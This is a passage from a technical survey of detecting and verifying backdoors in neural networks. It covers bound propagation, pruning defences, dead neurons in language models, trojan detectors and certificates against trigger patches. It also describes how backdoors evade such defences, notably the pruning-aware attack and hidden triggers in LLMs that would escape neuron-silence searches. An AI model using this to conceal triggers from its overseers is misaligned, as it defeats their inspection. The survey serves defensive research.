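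Narrowing the range of inputs makes the proofs easier, but they then cover fewer inputs. When Serra and colleagues considered only images whose pixel values sum to between 15 and 320, the range they had observed in MNIST, typical running times fell by about 18%. A neuron that is constant over these images could still respond to a trigger that turns most of the image white.

### From cheap bounds to exact answers

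Between IBP and MILP there are several methods that give tighter bounds than IBP at a lower cost than an exact solution. Two small examples show how they differ. In both of them x lies in [−1, 1] and the neuron in question always outputs zero. The pre-activations are:

neuron A: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5

neuron B: ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) − 0.25

The first two terms of neuron A add up to the absolute value of x, which is at most 1, so its pre-activation never exceeds −0.5. IBP cannot prove that the neuron is always off, because it gives each term the interval [0, 1] and the pre-activation the interval [−1.5, 0.5], as though both terms could be 1 at once.

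Symbolic methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN use linear functions of the inputs as bounds instead of plain numbers. For x between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the line joining its endpoints, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When CROWN adds the two bounds, x cancels and the sum is at most 1. The pre-activation is therefore at most −0.5, so the neuron is constant.

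In a deeper network, these methods start from a neuron's weighted sum and replace each term with a linear bound in terms of the previous layer. They repeat this back-substitution until only the inputs remain, then insert the range of the inputs. An upper bound on the sum requires a lower bound on the ReLU in each term with a negative weight. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule, while its successor α-CROWN searches for slopes that give a tighter result.

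Linear programming considers all the linear bounds together and finds the tightest bound they imply. Letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the MILP encoding into a linear program. For ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], H and S are both 1, so h ≤ a and s ≤ 1 − a. Adding these gives h + s ≤ 1, and since s = h − x, h ≤ (x + 1)/2, the line that CROWN used. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) says that solving a linear program for each neuron takes too much computation for large networks, and that most verifiers use bounds that require less.

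Neuron B is always off, because its pre-activation is −0.25 when x is negative and −x − 0.25 when x is positive. Linear programming cannot prove this because it allows a to be a fraction. At x = 0, the first ReLU can then output 0.5 while the second outputs 0, so the pre-activation appears to reach 0.25.

Branch and bound solves this by treating the two states of a ReLU as separate cases. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output 0 and the pre-activation is −0.25. If x ≥ 0, both are on and the pre-activation is x − 2x − 0.25, which is at most −0.25. In a larger network, the verifier splits one uncertain neuron after another and drops each case once its bound is tight enough to prove the claim. After it has split every uncertain neuron, each remaining case is linear, so the method always reaches an answer eventually, but n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2^n cases.

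| Method | Upper bound for neuron A | Upper bound for neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Symbolic bounds, best slopes | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear programming | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Branch and bound | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| MILP | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The last two methods are closely related, since MILP solvers also use branch and bound, solving a linear program for each case. Specialised verifiers replace the linear programs with fast symbolic bounds that run on graphics processors. Zhou and colleagues also use results from one case in others. Once the verifier has resolved the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, it adds the constraint a1 + a3 ≥ 1, which rules out that combination in the other cases and tightens the remaining bounds.

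Semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation than linear programming, also tracks products of neuron outputs and gives some of the tightest bounds of any method that doesn't split cases. However, Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that in networks of about ten layers or more, the semidefinite problem usually loses a property that solvers need for numerically reliable results. This happened even with only 20 neurons per layer. Their modified formulations solved 88% of the problems on which existing ones had failed.

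### Why no known method is always fast

Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU neuron is stable is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for deciding it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proof starts from an earlier hardness result about the sign of a network's output and adds a ReLU after the output, so that the output becomes the ReLU's pre-activation.

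One can see where the difficulty comes from by building a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle has m conditions such as "A or B or not C", and each letter is either true (1) or false (0). The expression 1 − ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it fails, and similar expressions work for the other conditions. To discourage inputs between 0 and 1, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each letter x, which is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The pre-activation of the last neuron is:

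(sum of the m scores) − m × (sum of the distances) − (m − 0.5)

If some choice of true and false satisfies all the conditions, the pre-activation is m − (m − 0.5) = 0.5, and the neuron switches on. If no choice does, the scores add up to at most m − 1 when every letter is 0 or 1. Moving a letter away from 0 or 1 can raise each score by no more than the distance moved, and the penalty cancels any gain, so the pre-activation never exceeds −0.5. The neuron is therefore stably inactive exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and a fast test for stability would also solve such puzzles quickly.

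NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and it doesn't establish how quickly the worst-case running time must grow. It also doesn't predict how long the check will take on a particular network. The five networks in the last row of the table of compression results had the same architecture and penalty, but ISA needed about 12 seconds for each of three of them and had not finished the other two after three hours. Someone who builds a network by hand could deliberately make the check difficult.

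### Stability inside today's verifiers

Verifiers now look for stable neurons mainly to reduce computation. REDNet, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, uses CROWN to find stable neurons, removes or merges them, and passes the smaller network to another verifier. In tests on 12 networks, it reduced the number of neurons by a factor of 10.6 on average. The largest network, an image classifier with 286,820 ReLU neurons, shrank to about 7,200 in 3.5 seconds. On the reduced networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN ran about 1.5 times as fast and proved 11 more properties within its time limit.

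Tighter bounds proved only slightly more neurons stable in these tests. In a six-layer MNIST network with 1,536 neurons, CROWN left about 992 not proven stable after 0.14 seconds, and α-CROWN left about 901 after 3.1 seconds. On the largest network, α-CROWN ran out of memory.

More recent verifiers search for stable neurons while calculating the bounds. In *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues (2025) test for stability at every step of back-substitution instead of waiting until the bounds reach the inputs. Each stable neuron found simplifies the remaining equations, which speeds up the calculation without loosening the bounds. Ueda and colleagues use α-CROWN to remove inactive neurons before the main calculation, but they note that it doesn't find all of them. Finding every one would require a complete method,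 which they consider almost as much work as the original verification problem and generally impractical.

REDNet achieves its large reductions in size for images very close to one given image, and most of the neurons it removes are stable only there. For example, if each pixel may change by 2/255, its interval has a radius of about 0.008, compared with 0.5 for the whole range from 0 to 1. The intervals in the first hidden layer are then about 64 times narrower than over the whole domain, so many more neurons are stable. A neuron that activates a backdoor would probably be among them, because it stays off near ordinary images. Removing it is correct for these images, since the trigger lies outside this neighbourhood, but doesn't show that the neuron is constant elsewhere.

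Splitting the domain can extend local results to all inputs. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) does this for networks that make decisions about people, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. It divides the possible inputs into groups, computes interval bounds for each group, and uses a solver to check individual neurons one layer at a time. Many more neurons are provably inactive within a group than over the whole domain. A neuron inactive in every group is constant over the domain, but one inactive in all groups except one may activate a backdoor. The approach suits tables with a few columns much better than images, because the number of groups grows quickly with the number of input variables.

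The size of network that a verifier can handle therefore depends heavily on the claim. When the claim covers only a small neighbourhood of one image, CROWN can bound networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Zhou and colleagues prove properties of large classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, image datasets with 100 and 200 classes. In the compression experiments, the largest networks analysed exactly over every possible image had 1,600 hidden neurons. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, Serra and colleagues treated neurons that never switched on for the training images as stably inactive, without proving that they were.

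Many transformers, the networks behind language models, use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which comes very close to zero for strongly negative pre-activations but does not stay exactly at zero. In exact arithmetic, a neuron with such an activation function is constant over a continuous range of inputs only if its pre-activation is constant too. For a useful search, researchers would have to look for neurons whose outputs vary by less than a chosen tolerance, and justify that choice.

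Attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, multiply together quantities that each depend on the input. Linear constraints cannot describe such products exactly, and interval bounds on them are loose. For example, if q lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds q × q by [−1, 1], although a square is never negative. Branch and bound also works for some functions other than ReLU, but a language model applies the same neurons at every position, so a verifier has to bound 1,000 copies of each neuron for a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A claim about every possible text also covers a far larger domain than the surroundings of one image. Proving that a neuron in a full-size language model is constant over all texts seems well beyond these methods, except in simple cases such as a neuron whose incoming weights are all zero.

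## Neurons that stay silent on test data

Proving that a neuron is constant becomes impractical in large networks, but it takes little compute to run a network of any size on a few thousand examples and record which neurons never activate. A neuron that outputs zero on every example is silent on that dataset, though it may activate on other inputs. In 2018, researchers at New York University used silence to remove backdoors from neural networks and described their method as the first effective defence against them.

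### Fine-Pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) considers a user who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company has full control of training and may return a network with a backdoor. The user has some clean examples that the company has never seen, but doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

Gu and colleagues found that images with a backdoor trigger activated neurons that were silent on clean images. Networks usually have more neurons than their task requires. When an attacker adds training examples that carry the trigger and a wrong label, some of the spare neurons apparently learn to detect the trigger. If so, deleting the neurons that are silent on clean data should remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy on that data.

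To test this, Liu and colleagues rebuilt three published backdoors. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face recogniser identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a spoken-digit recogniser label each digit as the next one. A sticky note on a sign made a traffic-sign detector report the wrong type of sign.

The defender runs the network on clean examples and records each neuron's average activation, then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, until accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Liu and colleagues set this amount at 4% and pruned only the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" is a channel, meaning the output of one filter across the image.

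Pruning reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for the sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for the noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% for the sticky note. For traffic signs, the success rate is the proportion of the network's accuracy lost when the note is present, so any wrong answer counts as a success.

The first deletions had no effect, because those channels responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Further deletions disabled the backdoors once 68% to 82% of the channels were gone, and accuracy started to fall only after that. Most of the quiet channels therefore had nothing to do with the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the channels the backdoor depends on have been deleted, so pruning can remove a backdoor without showing that there was one.

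### Decoys and retraining

Liu and colleagues then designed a pruning-aware attack on their own defence. The attacker trains the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of neurons. The other neurons are silent on both kinds of input, so the defender deletes them first and the backdoor survives.

In the face recogniser, about 84% of the channels were silent on both kinds of input. Pruning enough channels to disable the backdoor reduced accuracy on clean faces to below 23%. In the speech recogniser, reducing the attack's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with a 4% drop for the original attack.

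This is possible because an active ReLU neuron can output any positive value. A channel that outputs 2 for ordinary faces and 20 for the sunglasses is never silent, but at 20 it can outweigh all other evidence. A backdoor can also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active.

Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which the defender briefly retrains the pruned network on clean examples. Pruning is still needed because retraining alone is unreliable against the original attack, which uses neurons that are silent on clean data. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean example, the gradient for its weights is also zero, so retraining leaves them unchanged. The pruning-aware attack uses neurons that are active on clean data, and retraining does change those neurons' weights.

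The table gives the attack's success rate under each defence.

| Backdoor | No defence | Pruning only | Retraining only | Pruning, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original attack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, original attack | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, original attack | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 100% | ineffective | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78% | ineffective | 52% | 0% |
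| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 90% | ineffective | 42% | 37% |

The combined method never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and retraining took only minutes. But Liu and colleagues warned that an attacker might find weights whose backdoor would survive retraining on clean data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) later found the method much less effective. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, they report that after Fine-Pruning, backdoors made without poisoned training data still succeeded at least 81% of the time, and conventional ones 69% to 98% of the time.

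### What silence on n examples proves

If a neuron is silent on n independent examples of the inputs a network normally receives, we can say with 95% confidence that it is active on at most about 3/n of such inputs. This is because a neuron that is active on a fraction p of inputs has probability (1 − p)^n of being silent on all n examples, and when p = 3/n this is close to e^−3, or about 5%. With 10,000 test images the limit is 0.03%, so the neuron could still be active on about 300 of the next million images.

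That confidence level applies to a single neuron chosen in advance. To make the same claim about 10,000 neurons at once, the analyst has to divide the permitted 0.05 chance of error among them. Each neuron gets 0.05/10,000, which is about e^−12.2, and the limit rises from 3/n to about 12/n.

An exact proof of stability, by contrast, shows that no input in the domain can activate the neuron. The difference matters most when someone chooses the inputs deliberately. The 3/n limit only describes how often ordinary inputs activate the neuron, and an attacker will choose a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain.

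### Silent neurons in ordinary networks

Many ordinary networks have a lot of silent neurons, which limits the usefulness of searching for them. During training, a large change to the weights can leave a ReLU neuron dead, meaning that its pre-activation is below zero for every training example. The gradient for its own weights is then zero, so further updates to them can't bring it back.

In *Synaptic Stripping*, Whitaker and Whitley (2023) counted dead neurons in simple classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They counted a neuron as dead if it was silent on a validation set. They found 30 dead neurons out of 512 in a network with two layers of 256, 1,010 out of 2,048 with two layers of 1,024, and 2,610 out of 4,096 with four layers of 1,024. They note that some of these neurons might be active on the larger training set.

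Serra and colleagues, however, used exact proofs and found no stable neurons in smaller CIFAR-10 classifiers that they trained without a penalty on the weights. The two groups used different network sizes and training methods, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the expectation that many silent neurons are not constant and would be active on some other image.

Large language models also contain silent neurons, mostly in their early layers. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of text through OPT, a family of transformer models that use ReLU. The text included encyclopedia articles, legal documents and computer code. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, over 70% of the feed-forward neurons never activated. Smaller models had fewer silent neurons, and the second half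 of each network had almost none.

If the tokens were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.5 activations per 10 million tokens for each of these neurons. At that rate, a service that processes a billion tokens a day would still activate such a neuron about 150 times daily. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true upper bound is higher.

Voita and colleagues say the neurons may be permanently dead or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of them, because many active neurons in the same layers are very specialised. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that respond only to a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "weather". A neuron that responds only to a much rarer word would be silent throughout the test, just like a neuron that detects a secret trigger word.

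They also found neurons whose activity depends on a token's position in the text and hardly at all on the wording. A search for components that are insensitive to wording would also flag these neurons.

The share of dead neurons varies widely among newer models. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured the first, middle and last blocks of several models, where a block is one attention layer with its feed-forward layer. Most of these models use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so in those models they counted a neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. Dead neurons made up more than 20% of the first block in two models and less than 0.1% in the others. Storing each weight in only 8 or 4 bits hardly changed the counts.

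Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, traced many dead neurons to Muon, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Muon tends to make only small updates to neurons whose gradients are persistently small, so these neurons may never become useful. A modified optimiser prevented this in the researchers' own training runs. They then examined two published models trained with Muon, and counted a neuron as dead if both its activation and its influence on the weight updates were very low, rather than if it output exactly zero.

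In one of the models, Rnj-1, about 5,630 neurons were dead on each of three datasets (web text, computer code and mathematics), and more than 99% of them were the same neurons. Dewulf and colleagues conclude that these neurons contribute little to the model, whatever the subject. However, some of them could still respond to a secret trigger, because the trigger would probably be missing from all three datasets.

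| Model | Part of the model | Dead neurons | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | some early layers | over 70% | Voita and colleagues |
| OPT-6.7B | first block | 23% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Phi-2 | first block | 21.5% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Llama-2-7B | first block | 0.05% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Mistral-7B | first block | 0.02% | Singh and Sajjad |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | first block | 0.00% | Singh and Sajjad |
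| Rnj-1 | all feed-forward neurons | 1.1% | Dewulf and colleagues |
| Laguna-XS.2 | first layer | 28.6% | Dewulf and colleagues |

Some developers train networks to produce more zeros, because software can skip calculations that involve them. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained language models with ReLU and a penalty on the size of activations. A mild penalty made over 99% of the feed-forward activations zero, with a negligible effect on performance.

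The share of neurons that are off at any one moment can be much larger than the share that are dead. According to *BitSparse* (2026), about 92.7% of feed-forward activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, but many of these neurons may be active on other tokens. If every neuron were active on 7.3% of tokens, 47% of them would stay silent in a test with 10 random tokens, but only 0.05% would in a test with 100. A short test therefore lists many neurons as silent that would be active on other tokens.

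### Activations that barely change

A component can also be constant at a value other than zero. Many language models process text from left to right, so their calculations at the first position depend only on the first token. If the software always puts the same start marker there, every neuron gives the same output at that position for every text. A constancy scan that treated each position separately would correctly list every neuron as constant there.

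Other values are nearly constant even when the first word changes. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations thousands of times larger than typical ones. They always occur at the same few places in the running list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, and mainly when the model processes the first token or punctuation. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averaged −1277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1% of the average's magnitude. An activation of typical size averaged −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

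Sun and colleagues then replaced the two massive activations in this model with fixed values. When they used their average values, mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests went from 71.94% to 71.92%. When they used zero, it fell to 37.50%. These activations apparently act as constants that later layers depend on, like a neuron's bias.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. Setting massive activations to their averages again did almost no harm, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly between models. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, setting them to zero raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, from 5.13 to 8,977 for LLaMA-2-7B but only from 4.91 to 5.28 for Falcon-2-11B. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations.

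Near-constant activations are still common in newer models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, the whole activation vector at the affected token has almost the same direction and size across inputs. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes models, many of them for images or proteins, in which some activation entries are large at every token and hardly vary.

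Any search for constant parts will therefore produce many false alarms. If a backdoor in Rnj-1 used ten silent neurons, a search would list about 5,640 neurons, and 99.8% of them would be harmless. The length of the list wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since the proportion of dead neurons in the first block ranges from zero to more than a fifth across models with no known backdoor. Deleting everything on a list of near-constant components could also break a working model, as the experiments with massive activations show.

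### Later detectors

More recent detectors try to activate the backdoor or look for statistical signs of it across the whole model. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to activate it by changing every neuron's weights and bias by a small percentage, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. This can activate a silent neuron without the trigger. For example, if a neuron's weighted sum is 2.0 and its bias is −2.2, its pre-activation is −0.2 and it outputs zero. Raising the weights by 10% and moving the bias 10% closer to zero gives 2.2 − 1.98 = 0.22, so the neuron becomes active.

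The resulting errors tend to concentrate on the attacker's chosen label in a backdoored network, but are spread over many labels in a clean one. This effect varies between runs, so BAN also passes the final layer only the features that the network doesn't need for correct answers. If most predictions then have the same label, BAN reports a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues report that BAN's average detection rate is 9.99% higher than that of BTI-DBF, the best earlier method. They also found that BTI-DBF can miss BadNets, the first published backdoor attack on deep networks, because that method relies on the trigger's features being very different from ordinary ones. BAN is limited too, because its changes must be small or clean networks would also fail badly. For example, if a neuron has a weighted sum of 2.0 and a bias of −10, the same 10% changes raise its pre-activation only to −6.8, and it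 stays silent.

In TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams competed over several years to detect models with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. One of these, weight analysis, checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a reference set for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to detect statistically.

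Trigger inversion works backwards from the unwanted behaviour to an input pattern that causes it. It requires much more computation, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models got larger. Detectors built for one kind of model, such as image classifiers, often failed on another, such as language models, and took considerable work to adapt.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", which nobody planted. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit it much like a deliberate trigger. A working trigger found by a detector is therefore a real weakness, but not necessarily evidence of sabotage. Completely removing even a known backdoor without harming the model remains unsolved.

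For large language models, the report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Such a trigger might involve only neurons that ordinary text also activates, in which case a search for silent neurons would miss it.

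## Checking whether a small trigger can force one output

A search of individual neurons may find no sign of a backdoor that works through ordinary, active neurons. But a successful trigger still makes the classifier give the same label whatever the rest of the image shows, although most real triggers fail on a few images. An analyst can look for this constant or nearly constant label by bounding the network's output, instead of its neurons, over the set of images that carry the trigger.

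An analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't try every possibility. A 3 × 3 patch of grey pixels with 256 levels each has about 5 × 10^21 possible values, and it fits in 676 positions on a 28 × 28 image of a digit. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) gives a way to rule out all the values at once. The method takes a real image, keeps the pixels outside the patch fixed, and lets the patch take any value. If no value produces the target label on that image, no patch at that position can force the label on every image.

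Their definition of a backdoor has four parts: the height and width of a rectangular patch, its position, a target label and a success rate. The patch replaces the pixels under it and has the same content and position in every image. The success rate is the share of test images that the network assigns the target label when the patch is added. Verifying a network means showing that no patch of the stated size, at any position, reaches a chosen success rate for the target label.

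### A margin between two labels

Suppose an image has one background pixel p and one trigger pixel t, both between 0 and 1. The network's score for the target label is ReLU(t − p) + ReLU(p − t), and its score for the correct label is always 0.6. The margin is the target's score minus the correct label's score:

margin = ReLU(t − p) + ReLU(p − t) − 0.6

The trigger succeeds if the margin is positive. On an image with p = 0.5, interval bound propagation gives each ReLU the interval [0, 0.5] and the margin the interval [−0.6, 0.4]. Since the margin's interval includes both negative and positive values, it doesn't show whether a trigger can succeed. Symbolic bounds are tighter because t cancels when we add the bounds for the two ReLUs, leaving a total of at most 0.5. The margin then never exceeds −0.1, so no trigger works on this image.

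On a dark image with p = 0, the margin is t − 0.6, so the attack succeeds for any t above 0.6. On a light image with p = 1, the margin is 0.4 − t, so the attack succeeds for any t below 0.4. No single value of t fools both images, but a verifier can prove this only if it treats t as one variable shared by both.

### From a few images to a success rate

Pham and Sun apply this reasoning to a group of K images, one patch position at a time. For each image, they compute symbolic bounds on the scores with the patch pixels free and all other pixels fixed. If the target label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score on any image, no patch at that position can force the target label on all K images. Otherwise, they combine the linear constraints from all K images, with the patch pixels as shared variables, and pass them to a solver. If the bounds or the solver rule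 out every position, no patch of that size can force the target label on all K images.

This claim gets weaker as the group grows, because a trigger that works on 99 images out of 100 does not contradict it. A trigger with a 99% success rate would fail on at least one of 100 random images about 63% of the time. Pham and Sun therefore use many small random groups to draw conclusions about success rates.

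If a trigger has a success rate of 90%, it works on all five images in a random group with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. If such a trigger exists, the procedure can therefore prove at most 41% of groups safe. Pham and Sun keep drawing groups until a statistical test indicates whether the true share of provably safe groups is above or below 41%. They set the test's error rates at 1%, so the result is strong evidence, but not a proof about every image.

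The worked example is a ReLU network with three hidden layers of ten neurons. For target label 0, the test ended after 95 groups, the fewest possible with these settings, which means it had proved every group safe. Label 2 took 188 groups. The test's formula implies that 133 of them (71%) were proved safe, still well above 41%.

The group size is a compromise. With one image per group, some patch will often succeed, and the test is then inconclusive. With ten, the limit rises from 41% to 65%, so the procedure has to prove a larger share of groups safe, and each group takes longer to analyse.

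### Extracting a trigger when the proof fails

If the solver finds a solution, it may be a working trigger or only a result of loose bounds, so Pham and Sun test the proposed patch by running the network on the patched images. If the patch fails, they search for a better one by minimising a loss. Each image adds zero to the loss if the target label scores highest, and otherwise adds the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A total of zero means the patch fools the whole group. In the example with one dark and one light image, the total never falls below 0.2 because no shared trigger exists.

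The tool reports the network as unsafe only if a patch that fools the group also reaches the required success rate on the full test set. If the statistical test ends without enough proofs and without such a patch, the tool reports "unknown".

### Results on small networks

Pham and Sun used patches of 3 × 3 pixels to test 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons and used ReLU, sigmoid or tanh as the activation function. The other six were larger and included three convolutional networks and one network with three layers of 1,024 neurons.

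For each network and each of the ten target labels, they first asked whether any patch could fool all of the first 100 test images, leaving out images that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. In 455 of 510 cases (89%), including those for the six larger networks, they proved that no patch could. In the other 55 cases, either the search missed a real trigger or the bounds were too loose. Tanh networks had the most of these failures. The small networks took between 14 seconds and almost six hours each, and the larger ones between about six minutes and four hours, usually with ten processes running in parallel.

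They then tested six of the small networks for triggers with a given success rate. At 90%, with groups of five, they verified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Less reliable triggers are harder to exclude. At 80%, the procedure has to prove more than 67% of groups safe, and more tests ran out of time.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Time to exclude 90% triggers | Time to exclude 80% triggers |
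|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3 × 10 | 32 min | 56 min |
| ReLU, 5 × 50 | 342 min | 552 min |
| Sigmoid, 3 × 10 | 47 min | 93 min |
| Sigmoid, 5 × 50 | 477 min | 600 min (limit) |
| Tanh, 3 × 10 | 114 min | 51 min |
| Tanh, 5 × 50 | 600 min (limit) | 600 min (limit) |

In the smaller tanh network, the tool found two working triggers at the 80% level, for labels 2 and 5, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Pham and Sun suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, each a single change that fools a network on most images. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) notes that such a perturbation can be a small patch that pushes many different images into one class. The two patches therefore resemble the natural trojans in the TrojAI report.

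Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a deliberate backdoor by adding a white 3 × 3 square to a corner of 20% of the training images. They did not run the search on 12 of these, because the backdoor had not worked properly during training. In the other 33, the search recovered exactly this square, in 50 seconds on average. The test was easier than a real inspection because it used only images on which the planted square was known to fool the network. An inspector would have to draw images at random. If the trigger succeeds at least 80% of the time, about a third or more of random groups of five images would be suitable, so drawing at random should slow the search but not defeat it.

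### Triggers outside the family

A proof about 3 × 3 patches does not cover 5 × 5 patches. Larger patches are harder to check because every additional free pixel loosens the bounds. Eventually the check also stops being meaningful, because a patch large enough to contain a handwritten 7 should make a digit classifier output 7. Even a small change can rightly alter the label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a horizontal line across the top of a 1.

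Pham and Sun describe several extensions. If a backdoor affects only pictures of one person, the analyst can restrict the groups to those pictures. If the attacker blends the trigger with the image in a known proportion, the constraints stay linear. Triggers that cover the whole image will probably make the bounds too loose. A trigger that imitates a reflection is hard even to describe, because the analyst would have to know where the reflection falls. Certificates also don't protect against what *Blind Backdoors* calls semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a meaningful feature of an unaltered scene.

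For triggers of unusual shape, Pham and Sun suggest checking a square large enough to cover them and say that the result remains sound. This is true if a single image rules out the attack, but it can fail when the proof combines several images. Suppose the real trigger is one pixel and the analyst checks a two-pixel patch that covers it. The trigger works on one image only because the second pixel is dark there, and on another only because the second pixel is light there. No two-pixel patch works on both images, because it would give the second pixel the same value in each. A proof that no such patch exists would therefore not rule out the one-pixel trigger. Giving each image its own variable for the second pixel would fix this but loosen the bounds.

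### Faint changes to every pixel

Later certificates mostly cover a different kind of trigger, in which one faint pattern, shared by all images, changes every pixel slightly. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) computes a linear lower bound on each image's margin in terms of this pattern, then uses mixed-integer optimisation to find the pattern that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The number of yes/no variables depends on the number of images and labels, not neurons, so the optimisation remains manageable for larger networks.

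For one convolutional MNIST network, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, analyzing each image separately certified 40.7% of the images, and requiring the same pattern across all images certified 52.0%. Neither method certified any images for the largest MNIST network at that level. Zeng and colleagues also extend the result from a sample to the whole population of images. Using 1,000 images and changes of up to 6/255, they showed with 90% confidence that the first network's accuracy stays above 84.73% under any shared pattern.

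They tested the certificate on two backdoors. For a faint trigger with changes of at most 5/255, the backdoored network's certified accuracy fell sharply before the allowed change reached that size, while the same network trained on clean data showed no such drop. For a full-strength patch, the certificate could not distinguish the backdoored network from the clean one, because a limit wide enough to include a white patch on a black background lets every pixel take any value, and the bounds then certify nothing for either network.

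Newer tools tighten the bounds by comparing runs of the network more closely. Banerjee and Singh choose the slopes of the symbolic bounds for all images together, to make the bounds tightest where a shared pattern might succeed (2024, *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*). Their later tool with Suresh, RABBit, adds branch and bound (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024, *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*).

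The most recent of these tools is SABRE, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. It splits cases on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, instead of on whether one neuron is on or off. It solved more of the 817 test problems than tools that split on single neurons. SABRE checks that small input changes anywhere in the domain cause only small output changes. Fukuda and colleagues say that verifying such properties is much less explored than verifying robustness around a single image. This check is different from showing that no trigger patch exists, and SABRE can still return "unknown".

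### How hard the exact question is

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies a stricter definition, in which a patch must force the target label on every input in the domain. Under this definition, the classifier is constant whenever the patch is present. A practical backdoor that fails on a single image would not qualify, but the strictness makes it possible to prove how hard it is to check whether such a patch exists.

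Checking whether a given patch works on every input is an ordinary verification problem. Checking whether any such patch exists adds a search over patches. Wurm proves that, for ReLU networks and patches whose pixels take values from a finite list, this second problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that most researchers believe are distinct. Robustness checks belong to the first level. Unless the two levels are equal, no program could solve the patch problem in polynomial time for every network, even if it could instantly get correct answers to robustness checks. Pham and Sun's tool doesn't contradict this result because it can answer "unknown".

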